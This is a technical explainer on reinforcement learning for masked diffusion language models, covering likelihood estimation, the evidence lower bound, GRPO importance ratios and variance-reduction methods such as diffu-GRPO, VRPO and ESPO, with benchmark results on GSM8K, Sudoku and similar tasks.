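# Reinforcement learning for diffusion language models, and the limits of likelihood-based objectives

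## How diffusion language models write text and how reward training works

A diffusion language model generates text by starting with a blank or scrambled sequence and refining the whole sequence step by step. Most language models in use are instead autoregressive, which means they write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from left to right, and each token depends only on the ones before it. The most common open diffusion models for text are masked diffusion language models, which start with a placeholder, called a mask, in every position of the answer and replace the masks with tokens in no fixed order until no masks remain.

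Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training. The model generates answers, a program or a second model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Researchers designed the standard algorithms for autoregressive models, which write text from left to right. These algorithms use the probability that the model assigns to a finished answer, which an autoregressive model can provide with almost no extra computation. Masked diffusion models don't allow this probability to be computed in practice, except in some special cases, so a training method has to use a substitute or do without it.

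Diffusion is attractive mostly for its speed, because one run of the network can produce several tokens. It can also fill in tokens in any order, which lets it use text on both sides of a gap. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1,000 tokens per second per user for Mercury, a commercial model from Inception. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes an open family of models scaled to 100 billion parameters. As of October 2026, however, nobody had trained a diffusion language model with the parameters, data and compute of the leading autoregressive models.

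### Masking and the denoiser

For a sequence $x$ of $n$ tokens, training draws a masking level $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1, then replaces each token with a mask independently with probability $t$ to produce $x_t$. About one token in ten is masked at $t = 0.1$, and about nine in ten at $t = 0.9$. The denoiser, a network with weights $\theta$, takes $x_t$ and returns, for each masked position $i$, a probability $p_\theta(x_i \mid x_t)$ for every token in the vocabulary. It is a transformer, like the networks behind autoregressive models, but it can use tokens after a position as well as before it to make a prediction.

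The training loss is a weighted cross-entropy over the masked positions:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_t}\Big[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \text{masked}} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_t)\Big].$$

The sum is close to zero when the denoiser gives high probability to the tokens that masking removed. The weight $1/t$ evens out the masking levels, since lightly masked texts have few terms in the sum and heavily masked texts would otherwise dominate.

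BERT, Google's 2018 model for analysing text, was trained to fill in blanks in nearly the same way, but with a fixed masking rate. Masked diffusion models can generate text because their masking rate is random, so training covers every stage from fully masked text to complete text. *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2024) derived a loss of this form from the general theory of diffusion models. Models trained with it came within 15 to 25% of the perplexity of autoregressive models (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts held-out text, so lower is better).

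Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, then applied the recipe at a much larger scale. They trained LLaDA, a model with 8 billion parameters, from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. To turn it into an assistant, they fine-tuned it on 4.5 million prompt-response pairs, using the same loss but masking only the response.

### From blanks to an answer

To generate text with such a model, the user first sets a length and a number of steps, say 256 positions and 128 steps. The decoder, the procedure that turns the denoiser's probabilities into text, places 256 masks after the prompt and runs the denoiser once to get a distribution for every masked position. It fills in all of them, keeps a few of the new tokens, masks the rest again, and repeats with the slightly fuller text. In LLaDA's scheme, a step from masking level $t$ to a lower level $s$ masks again, on average,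 a fraction $s/t$ of the positions it just filled. With 256 positions and 128 steps, the decoder keeps two new tokens per step. Tokens kept in earlier steps stay fixed, although some newer models can also revise them.

Filling more positions per step is faster but can produce mismatched words, because the decoder draws all the tokens of one step independently of each other, given the text visible at the start of the step. Kuleshov and colleagues give the example of "she sell". Suppose "she" and "they" are equally likely in one position, and "sells" and "sell" in the next. Filling both positions at once then produces "she sell" a quarter of the time and "they sells" another quarter, so half of the outputs are ungrammatical. Filling them one after the other lets the verb depend on the pronoun. Dieleman (2026), in *Continuous diffusion language models*, notes that a model of this kind that fills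 every position in a single step cannot represent any correlation between tokens.

According to the theory behind the loss, decoders should choose at random which tokens to keep, but in practice they use low-confidence remasking, which keeps the tokens to which the denoiser gave the highest probability and masks the others again. Decoders can also divide the answer into blocks and finish each block before starting the next. Nie and colleagues call this semi-autoregressive decoding, since the blocks run from left to right while the order inside a block stays free. They compared the options on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, with 512 positions and 256 steps. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

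| Decoder | LLaDA 8B Base | LLaDA 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Random remasking | 52.3 | 72.0 |
| Low-confidence remasking | 64.7 | 12.9 |
| Low-confidence remasking in blocks of 32 | 64.4 | 73.8 |

The collapse to 12.9 comes from padding in the fine-tuning data. Nie and colleagues padded short responses with end-of-text tokens, so the fine-tuned denoiser predicts these tokens with high confidence. A decoder that keeps the most confident predictions at any position fills the answer with end-of-text tokens. Decoding in blocks prevents this because the decoder must fill in the beginning of the answer before the end. The weights are identical in all three rows of the last column, so the answers depend on the decoder as well as the denoiser.

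### The probability of a finished answer

For an autoregressive model the probability of an answer is a product with one factor per token:

$$p_\theta(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

Computing the answer's probability takes one forward pass, which is a single run of the network on the finished answer. Because each position's output depends only on earlier tokens, that pass gives all $n$ factors at once.

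A masked diffusion model can reach the same answer along many trajectories. Write $\sigma_k$ for the set of positions filled at step $k$, $x_{\sigma_{<k}}$ for the text revealed before that step, and $\pi$ for the rule by which the decoder picks positions. In the notation of Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026), in *DUEL*, the sequence likelihood is

$$p_\theta^{\pi}(x) = \sum_{\sigma}\ \prod_{k} \pi(\sigma_k \mid x_{\sigma_{<k}}) \prod_{i\in\sigma_k} p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{\sigma_{<k}}).$$

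The sum runs over every way of filling the answer. If the decoder fills one position at a time, there are $n!$ ways to fill $n$ positions, which is 6 for three tokens, 3,628,800 for ten, and a number with 507 digits for 256. Allowing steps that fill several positions raises the count for ten tokens to about 102 million. Each way requires a separate series of forward passes because the denoiser conditions on different partial texts.

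The number of denoiser runs needed is smaller than the factorial, because different orders pass through the same partial texts and the result for each text can be reused. But a 256-token answer has $2^{256}$ partly masked versions, roughly $10^{77}$, which is still too many to run the denoiser on.

An exception is decoding with a deterministic rule for picking positions, such as low-confidence remasking. Only one trajectory can then lead to a given answer, so every other term of the sum is zero. Turok and colleagues use this to compute exact likelihoods with one generation per answer. The method does not work for decoders that pick positions at random or go back to tokens already revealed.

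### The evidence lower bound

The training loss is tied to this likelihood by an inequality. Suppose that the decoder fills one position at a time and picks it uniformly at random. Every order then has probability $1/n!$, and the sequence likelihood is the average, over all orders, of a product of $n$ token probabilities. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

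$$\log p_\theta(x) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\sigma}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_{\sigma(k)} \mid x_{\sigma(<k)}) \;=\; \mathrm{ELBO}(x).$$

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. It also involves all $n!$ orders, but it is an average of sums, so a few random samples give an unbiased estimate of it.

To see that it equals the training loss with the sign reversed, look at the moment when $\ell$ positions remain masked. Under a random order, every set of $\ell$ masked positions is equally likely, and so is each of the $\ell$ candidates for the next position. That moment therefore contributes, on average, $1/\ell$ times the sum of log-probabilities over the masked positions. Adding up $\ell = 1, \dots, n$ gives the ELBO. The loss arrives at the same weights by another road. The chance of exactly $\ell$ masks at level $t$, multiplied by $1/t$ and averaged over $t$, is

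$$\int_0^1 \frac{1}{t}\binom{n}{\ell}\,t^{\ell}(1-t)^{n-\ell}\,dt = \frac{1}{\ell}.$$

*Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data* (2024) proves that masked diffusion models are equivalent to models that predict tokens in any order. Pre-training a masked diffusion model thus maximises the ELBO of the training texts.

The variational gap is the log of the sequence likelihood minus the ELBO. Suppose a denoiser generates the two-token answer "4" followed by "2", filling in one token at a time. If it fills in the "4" first, with probability 0.5, and then the "2", with probability 0.8, the answer has probability 0.40. If it fills in the "2" first, with probability 0.2, and then the "4", with probability 0.5, the answer has probability 0.10. The sequence likelihood under a random order is the average of the two, 0.25, and its log is −1.39. The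 ELBO is the average of $\log 0.40$ and $\log 0.10$, which is −1.61, so the gap is 0.22. Under one-at-a-time decoding, a denoiser with perfectly consistent predictions would have no gap, because every order would give the same probability, but training does not force the predictions to be consistent.

The ELBO also assumes a random decoding order, which large models do not use. Turok and colleagues measured how the loose bound and the wrong order together affect a well-known estimate. Under the ELBO, masked diffusion needs about 16 times the training compute of an autoregressive model to reach the same loss. The figure falls to about 9 times when the same trained models are evaluated by exact likelihood under left-to-right unmasking. In reinforcement learning, the difference between the distribution that the objective assumes and the one that the decoder samples from is called training-inference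 mismatch.

### Learning from rewards

A reward is a number assigned to a finished answer. For a mathematics problem, a short program called a verifier can compare the final result with the known solution and return 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Where no program can judge, developers ask people which of two answers is better and train a reward model on their choices. The usual method, described in the survey *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026), fits scores $r$ so that the probability of preferring answer $a$ to answer $b$ is $1/(1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))})$.

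The aim is to raise the average reward of the answers that the model generates, $J(\theta) = \sum_x p_\theta(x)\,r(x)$, for each prompt. Since the derivative of $p_\theta(x)$ equals $p_\theta(x)$ times the derivative of $\log p_\theta(x)$, the gradient is

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[\,r(x)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(x)\,\big].$$

This is the policy gradient, where "policy" means the model that acts. Trainers sample some answers, called rollouts, and raise the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward. The reward need not be differentiable, so a yes-or-no verifier is enough. But the formula includes the gradient of $\log p_\theta(x)$, and for a masked diffusion model, $\log p_\theta(x)$ is the logarithm of the enormous sum above.

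Raw rewards make for noisy updates. Subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and the derivative of a constant is zero. A good choice of constant is the average reward for the prompt, and the difference that remains is the advantage. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to predict that average. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the second network. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and standardises their rewards:

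$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If two answers out of eight are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no reward signal. Some versions, such as *SPG* (Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues, 2025), subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation, which would give advantages of 0.75 and −0.25 in the first example. In either version, the wrong answers have negative weights, so the update has to lower their log-probability. The quality of any stand-in for the likelihood therefore matters both when the update raises log-probabilities and when it lowers them.

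Generating answers is slow, so trainers usually make several updates with one batch. After the first update the model is no longer the one that produced the batch. The importance ratio corrects for this. It is the probability of an answer under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}.$$

Weighting each advantage by $\rho$ makes the average over old samples equal to the average over new ones. The correction becomes unreliable when the two models drift apart, and PPO and GRPO therefore cap it, maximising

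$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

with a small $\varepsilon$, often around 0.2. An answer with positive advantage stops contributing once its ratio exceeds $1+\varepsilon$, and one with negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below $1-\varepsilon$.

GRPO for autoregressive models applies the formula to each token, using the ratio of the two models' probabilities for that token given the ones before it, and then averages over the tokens and the group. One forward pass through each model gives all of these ratios. *GDSD* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that with a diffusion model, the ratio is intractable both for a token and for the whole answer. Rough estimates can distort the ratio badly, because it is the exponential of a difference between log-likelihoods. An error of 0.5 in that difference can turn a ratio of 1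 into 1.65, well outside the range of 0.8 to 1.2 that a clipping band of 0.2 allows.

Ma and colleagues describe another view of the process, in which the partly masked text is a state, each denoising step is an action, and a single reward comes at the end. The probability of one step is easy to compute, even though the total over all trajectories is not. The drawback is that training must then deal with the many steps of each answer.

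### The penalty for leaving the reference model

A model that maximises reward alone may drift into odd text that happens to score well, or lose abilities which the reward does not measure. Trainers therefore often keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and subtract a penalty for moving away from it. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$, which is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. For a given prompt the objective becomes

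$$F(p) = \sum_x p(x)\,r(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\beta > 0$ sets how much reward a given departure must earn.

If $p$ could be any distribution over answers, this problem would have an exact solution. Define

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_x p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(x) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)} + \beta\log Z$. Put this in place of $r(x)$ in the objective. The terms with $p_{\text{ref}}$ cancel, and what remains is

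$$F(p) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $p$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero exactly when $p = p^*$, so $p^*$ is the optimum. This reward-tilted distribution is the reference distribution with each answer reweighted by the exponential of its scaled reward.

Suppose the reference model solves a problem 20% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With $\beta = 0.5$, the probability of each right answer is multiplied by $e^2 \approx 7.4$, and after rescaling the tilted model is right about 65% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is right more than 99.9% of the time. In both cases the right answers keep their relative probabilities, and so do the wrong ones. An answer that the reference model can never produce still has probability zero under the tilted distribution, whatever its reward.

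Adding a constant to the reward changes nothing, because $Z$ absorbs it, so an advantage measured from a fixed average can take the reward's place. Trainers can also split the penalty between the reference model and the model from the previous round. With weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$ on the two, and $\psi$ as the scale of the advantage, the same argument leads to

$$p^*(x) \propto p_{\text{old}}(x)^{1-\lambda}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)^{\lambda}\,e^{\psi A(x)},$$

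which is the form that Tang and colleagues use. For diffusion models the formula has a practical appeal. It describes the end point of training, and a method can try to move the denoiser towards that end point without following the policy gradient. The obstacle is $Z$, a sum over every possible answer.

### The usual test bed

Much of the research on reward training for diffusion language models uses the same two open models, LLaDA-8B-Instruct and Dream-7B. LLaDA-8B-Instruct is the fine-tuned version of LLaDA, and it is a clean starting point because Nie and colleagues gave it no reinforcement learning. Dream-7B's developers fine-tuned it from Qwen2.5, an autoregressive model, according to *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026). A method that works on both models has at least been shown to work with two kinds of pre-training.

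The four standard tasks all have answers that a program can check. GSM8K is the set of grade-school math word problems on which Nie and colleagues compared decoders. MATH500 consists of 500 harder problems from mathematics competitions. In Countdown, the model must combine a few given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Sudoku uses a 4×4 grid in which every row, column and 2×2 box must contain each digit from 1 to 4 once. In the main comparison by Wang and colleagues, the decoder fills the 256 positions of each answer in 128 steps, two per step. Some papers add programming tasks such as HumanEval and MBPP, where the verifier runs the generated code against tests.

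Both models are small by the standards of 2026, and *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* reports that LLaDA trailed autoregressive models such as Qwen2.5 even when it was released. Scores also depend on the decoding settings. Before any reward training, LLaDA-8B-Instruct solves 73.8% of GSM8K with 512 positions and 75.3% with 256, so a gain of one or two points between methods means little unless they use the same decoding settings. Samplers also let researchers trade diversity for quality, and Dieleman complains that papers in the wider field that don't account for this can make one model look better than another when the two only strike a different balance.

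## Estimating the likelihood of a finished answer

The simplest way to run GRPO on a diffusion model is to keep the algorithm unchanged and use an estimate wherever it needs the log-probability of an answer. Each update needs this estimate under the current model and the model that sampled the answer, and also under the reference model if there is a penalty for diverging from it. The compute required for an estimate depends mostly on the number of forward passes per model. Passes through the current model take the most compute and memory, because training has to store their intermediate results and send gradients back through them. Nie and colleagues estimated likelihoods for LLaDA by averaging over 128 random maskings of an answer, which is practical for a benchmark but not for every answer in every update. The estimators in this section use between one and sixteen passes.

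### One pass over a fully masked answer

The first policy-gradient method for masked diffusion language models was diffu-GRPO, which Zhao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) introduced in *d1*. It replaces every token of a finished answer with a mask, runs the denoiser once, and reads off, at each position, the probability of the token that the answer has there. The sum of the logarithms stands in for the log-likelihood:

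$$\log p_\theta(x \mid c) \;\approx\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid c', \mathbf{m}).$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $c'$ is the same prompt with some of its tokens masked at random, and $\mathbf{m}$ is the fully masked answer. Strictly, the surrogate is an average over all such prompt masks, as in *Diffusion-State Policy Optimization for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Oba, Furuta and Okazaki, 2026), but each update of diffu-GRPO draws one mask and uses it for all three models. Random prompt masking counteracts overfitting because each update uses a slightly different version of the same data. Zhao and colleagues could therefore make more updates per batch, which saved computation by reducing the time spent generating new answers.

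The surrogate multiplies the token probabilities as if the tokens were independent, which is known as a mean-field approximation. In Kuleshov and colleagues' example, each of the words "she", "they", "sells" and "sell" has probability 0.5 when the answer is still blank, so the surrogate gives both "she sells" and "she sell" a probability of 0.25. A decoder that fills one position at a time produces "she sells" half of the time and never produces "she sell". The surrogate would be exact only for a decoder that filled the whole answer in a single step.

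The update also ignores how the tokens in an answer depend on one another. If "she sells" earns a reward, the gradient raises the probability of "she" in the first position and "sells" in the second, each predicted from a blank answer. A decoder with 128 steps runs the denoiser on a blank answer only at the first step. The gradient does not directly raise the probability of "sells" once "she" is in place, which is the prediction that makes the sentence grammatical. Similarly, the final number in a worked mathematics problem depends on the lines before it, but the surrogate scores that number with all of those lines hidden.

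Even so, diffu-GRPO improved LLaDA-8B-Instruct on all four standard tasks. With 256 positions, and without the supervised fine-tuning that d1 adds beforehand, accuracy rose from 76.7 to 79.8% on GSM8K, from 32.4 to 37.2% on MATH500 and from 19.5 to 31.3% on Countdown. On Sudoku, where every digit constrains the others, it rose from 6.7 to only 12.9%.

### Random masks and the evidence lower bound

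The ELBO is the natural next candidate, since it scores each token in many different contexts. A Monte Carlo estimate of it takes $M$ random draws. Each draw picks a number of masks $\ell_j$ uniformly from 1 to $n$, masks that many tokens at random to give a text $x^{(j)}$, and scores the hidden tokens:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ELBO}}(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{n}{\ell_j}\sum_{i\ \text{masked}}\log p_\theta(x_i \mid c, x^{(j)}).$$

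This estimate takes $M$ forward passes per model. Ou, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* that it has the same average as the version with a masking level $t$ and a weight $1/t$, but a lower variance. For example, if every token had the same log-probability in every context, the formula above would give the exact answer from any single draw. With $t = 0.1$ and 256 tokens, the other version would mask about 26 tokens, give or take five, but always multiply by 10, so its estimate would be off by about 19% in a typical draw.

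Real denoisers give different probabilities in different contexts, and a single draw can be far from the average. The two-token answer "4", "2" from the previous section has an ELBO of −1.61. If the draw masks both tokens, the estimate is $\log 0.5 + \log 0.2 = -2.30$, the same as the mean-field surrogate. If it masks only the "2", the estimate is $2\log 0.8 = -0.45$, and if it masks only the "4", $2\log 0.5 = -1.39$. The first case has probability one half and the others a quarter each, so the estimates average to the ELBO, but their standard deviation is 0.77. Averaging more draws brings the estimate closer to the ELBO but doesn't close the gap between the ELBO and the true log-likelihood of −1.39. The next section covers this systematic error.

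*MMaDA* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) used one such draw per update to train a diffusion model that handles both text and images. Its algorithm, UniGRPO, leaves the prompt intact and masks a random part of the answer. The share masked changes with every update on the same batch. The first share is random and the later ones are evenly spaced over the remaining range, so the updates cover both lightly and heavily masked versions of the answer. Like diffu-GRPO, UniGRPO needs one pass per model per update, but most of the tokens now have some of the answer as context. It forms a separate importance ratio for each masked token but, as Ou and colleagues point out, leaves out the weight $1/t$, so the terms no longer add up to the ELBO. Visible tokens receive no score, and at a masking level of 0.25 they make up three quarters of the answer.

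Coupled-GRPO, introduced in *DiffuCoder* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), adds a second pass to score the tokens the first leaves visible. It draws masks in complementary pairs, so each token is hidden under exactly one mask and gets one score per pair. Each score uses part of the answer as context, unless one mask happens to cover everything. The remaining error comes from which tokens happen to be visible together. The conference version of *DiffuCoder* reports a gain of 4.4% on EvalPlus, a set of programming problems with extended tests, and the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) reports that training took only about 21,000 samples.

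### What noise does to the importance ratio

An unbiased estimate of a log-likelihood does not give an unbiased importance ratio, because the ratio is the exponential of a difference between two such estimates. Suppose the estimated log-ratio is the true one plus Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance $v$. The average of the estimated ratio is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\rho] = \rho\,e^{v/2},$$

and its standard deviation is $\rho\,\sqrt{e^{v}(e^{v}-1)}$. With $v = 1$ and a true ratio of 1, the average is 1.65 and the standard deviation 2.16. The errors don't cancel over a large batch, since overestimates are larger than underestimates.

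Clipping limits overestimates of the ratio only for answers with positive advantage. The gradient of the clipped objective multiplies each answer's contribution by $\hat\rho$, or by zero if the answer is clipped. When the advantage is positive, the upper limit of 1.2 removes the large overestimates. When the advantage is negative, only the lower limit of 0.8 applies, so nothing caps the overestimates. The table shows the resulting weights for a true ratio of 1, where both should be 1, assuming that the noise is independent of the rest of the gradient.

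| Variance of the log-ratio | Average ratio | Ratios between 0.8 and 1.2 | Average weight, positive advantage | Average weight, negative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 16% | 0.34 | 1.47 |
| 0.25 | 1.13 | 31% | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 95% | 0.96 | 1.00 |

At a variance of 1, noise alone makes the update lower the likelihood of wrong answers about four times as strongly as it raises the likelihood of right ones.

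The obvious remedy is to take more draws, since the variance is inversely proportional to their number. Total computation grows more slowly than the number of draws, because generating the answers already takes many passes. Ou and colleagues count $2ND(K + 6\mu M)$ arithmetic operations per answer for a model with $N$ parameters, where $D$ is the sequence length, $K$ the number of decoding steps, $\mu$ the number of updates per batch and $M$ the number of complementary pairs of masks. The factor 6 arises because each pair needs two passes, and each pass, including its gradient, takes three times the computation of a forward pass alone. With 256 decoding steps and eight updates, going from one pair to four raises the count by 47%. Measured training time rose by 61%, from 5.6 to 9.1 hours per 100 steps. The extra draws sped up learning considerably on Sudoku but made little difference on Countdown.

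### Sharing the masks between two models

A cheaper remedy came from work on preference data. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*, trained LLaDA on 350,000 pairs of answers, each with a preferred answer $x^+$ and a rejected one $x^-$. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model during training. It takes the expression for the reward in terms of $p^*$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ and puts it into the formula for the probability of a preference, where the awkward term $\log Z$ cancels because both answers belong to the same prompt. With ELBOs in place of log-likelihoods, the loss is $-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$ with the score

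$$s = \beta\big[\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(x^+) - \mathrm{ELBO}_{\text{ref}}(x^+)\big] - \beta\big[\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(x^-) - \mathrm{ELBO}_{\text{ref}}(x^-)\big].$$

All four terms are noisy, and the loss is a curved function of the score $s$, so noise in the score biases the loss and adds to its variance. Zhu and colleagues prove that the bias is at most the average standard deviation of the score, and that the noise adds at most four times the score's variance to the variance of the loss. Reducing the score's variance therefore limits both errors.

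Their method, variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO), does this in three ways. It takes eight draws for each ELBO, it spends them on eight different masking levels instead of several masks at one level, and it uses the same masks for the current model and the reference model. The last step works because the variance of a difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(a - b) = \mathrm{Var}(a) + \mathrm{Var}(b) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(a, b).$$

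The two models start from the same weights, so a mask that lowers one model's likelihood estimate for an answer also lowers the other's, and subtracting the estimates cancels most of the error. The ablation shows how much each step contributes. GSM8K and HumanEval scores are percentages of problems solved, and Arena-Hard is a benchmark of difficult chat prompts.

| Draws per ELBO | Shared masks | Variance of the score | GSM8K | HumanEval | Arena-Hard |
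|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 44.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 13.5 |
| 4, all at one masking level | yes | 7.3 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 |
| 4, at four levels | yes | 2.2 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 13.9 |
| 8, at eight levels | yes | 1.0 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 14.3 |
| 4, at four levels | no | 2,183.7 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 15.6 |

Using separate masks for the two models raises the variance of the estimated score about a thousandfold. If their estimates are equally noisy, this implies a correlation of about 0.999 between them when the masks are shared. Benchmark results change much less, with GSM8K falling by 0.8 points, HumanEval falling by 4.2, and Arena-Hard improving. This is partly because the slope of the DPO loss with respect to the score always lies between −1 and 0, which limits the weight a wrong score can give a pair in the update. The importance ratio in GRPO has no such limit for answers with negative advantage.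 With separate masks, the DPO gradient variance due to the estimates rose only from 2.5 to 10.6, less than the 13.0 with a single shared draw.

Sharing masks adds no computation, and other methods now use it too. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies it to feedback that labels single answers as good or bad. Ou and colleagues use it, together with complementary masks, to estimate the importance ratio. At the first update on a batch, the current model and the sampling model are identical, so the estimated ratio is exactly 1 for any choice of shared masks, whereas separate masks would introduce error even at this step.

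### One ratio for the whole answer

UniGRPO and coupled-GRPO split the estimate into one ratio per token, as GRPO does for autoregressive models. Ou and colleagues argue that this is wrong in principle. The token probabilities of an autoregressive model multiply to the probability of the answer, but a token's share of the ELBO is an average over contexts with visible tokens on both sides. Only the sum of the shares bounds the answer's log-likelihood, and the exponential of a single share is not the probability of any event. Their method, ELBO-based sequence-level policy optimisation (ESPO), treats the whole answer as one action with one ratio.

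Used directly, that ratio is unworkable, because the difference between two ELBOs grows with the length of the answer. ESPO divides it by the length before taking the exponential, an idea from GSPO, a method for autoregressive models:

$$\hat\rho = \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{n}\big[\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(x) - \mathrm{ELBO}_{\text{old}}(x)\big]\Big).$$

Suppose a draw masks 10 of an answer's 256 tokens, and an update raises each masked token's log-probability by 0.02. The weight $n/\ell$ is 25.6, so each masked token's contribution to the ELBO rises by 0.51. The token-level ratio is then 1.67 for the ten masked tokens, far outside the clipping band, and 1 for the other 246. The ratio for the whole answer is $e^{5.12}$, about 167. Dividing the log-ratio by the answer's length before exponentiating reduces the ratio to 1.02.

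Dividing by the length shrinks the noise by the same factor. A standard deviation of 5 in the ELBO difference becomes 0.02 in the log-ratio, which is harmless according to the table above. The result, however, is the 256th root of an importance ratio, so an answer that has become 167 times as probable is treated as only 2% more probable. ESPO is therefore more stable but loses most of the correction for old samples. This did little harm on the planning tasks, where Ou and colleagues varied the number of updates per batch and reached similar rewards in every setting.

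The penalty for moving away from the reference model also has to be estimated carefully. GRPO usually estimates the KL divergence with $k_3$, which is $e^{d} - 1 - d$, where $d$ is the log-probability under the reference model minus that under the current one. If $d$ is 5.12, $k_3$ is 161. ESPO uses $k_2$, which is $d^2/2$ and gives 13. In tests on Sudoku, rewards stayed low with $k_3$ and rose steadily with $k_2$. Training collapsed with $k_1$, the plain difference in log-probabilities, because its gradient averages to zero and so doesn't keep the model close to the reference.

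Ou and colleagues also used Sudoku to compare the four combinations of mean-field or ELBO estimates with token-level or whole-answer ratios. Both mean-field versions learned little. The token-level ELBO learned at first and then collapsed, and only the whole-answer ELBO rose steadily to a high reward. Averaged over three answer lengths, ESPO raised LLaDA's score from 15.7 to 86.0% on Sudoku and from 18.7 to 81.0% on Countdown, but only from 75.9 to 82.0% on GSM8K.

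The ablation is good evidence that the choice of ratio matters, but weaker evidence for the argument from principle. The token-level version kept the large weights from the example above, so noise alone could explain its collapse. Mean-field estimates also don't always fail on Sudoku. In the same paper's benchmark, diffu-GRPO raised Dream-7B's score from 8.5% to 61.7%.

### Choosing which masks to draw

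*Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2025) attributes most of the variance of the ELBO estimate to the random choice of masking level, because predicting tokens in an almost complete text is very different from predicting them in an almost blank one. The loss changes smoothly with the masking level, and its curve has a similar shape for many prompts. The ELBO is the area under this curve, so evaluating the loss at a few fixed levels, as in numerical integration, gives a better estimate than picking levels at random.

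Decoding in blocks adds another source of noise. To match this decoding order, a blockwise surrogate picks a block, masks part of it and everything after it, and leaves the earlier blocks visible. It then averages the log-probabilities of the masked tokens and scales the result by the answer's length. The code that Wang and colleagues released for SPG picks the blocks at random. With four blocks and four draws, there is a 91% chance ($1 - 4!/4^4$) that at least one block is never picked.

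He, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2026), in *See Every Block Once*, draw each block exactly once instead, and still choose the masks inside it at random. The average of the estimate does not change. If $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between the blocks' average scores and $\sigma_w^2$ the average variance within a block, then with $C$ blocks and $C$ draws

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{random}} = \frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}{C}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}_{\text{each once}} = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{C}.$$

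On LLaDA, the variance within blocks is 8 to 12% of the variance between blocks, so differences between blocks cause about nine tenths of the noise. Four draws, one per block, estimate the surrogate about as accurately as 32 random draws. The table gives the percentage of problems solved after 4,000 training steps in runs that differ only in how they pick the blocks.

| | Before training | Random blocks | Each block once |
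|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.3 | 76.2 | 82.3 |
| MATH500 | 31.8 | 34.4 | 38.0 |
| Countdown | 19.1 | 44.1 | 66.4 |
| Sudoku | 26.6 | 61.2 | 91.4 |
| HumanEval | 27.4 | 34.8 | 36.6 |
| Average | 36.2 | 50.1 | 62.9 |

The 12.8-point gain is large for such a small change, but lower variance may not be the reason for it. He, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira measured the variance of the policy gradient itself in the middle of training on GSM8K and MATH500, and found that it was still 79 to 96% of its value with random blocks. Two blocks can have very different log-probabilities without changing the weights in very different directions, so less variable estimates don't necessarily make the updates less variable. The gain could also come from coverage, since every part of the answer now contributes to every update, but the experiments don't separate the two explanations. The advantage also shrinks with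 more draws, averaging 0.3 points over GSM8K and MATH500 with eight draws for four blocks.

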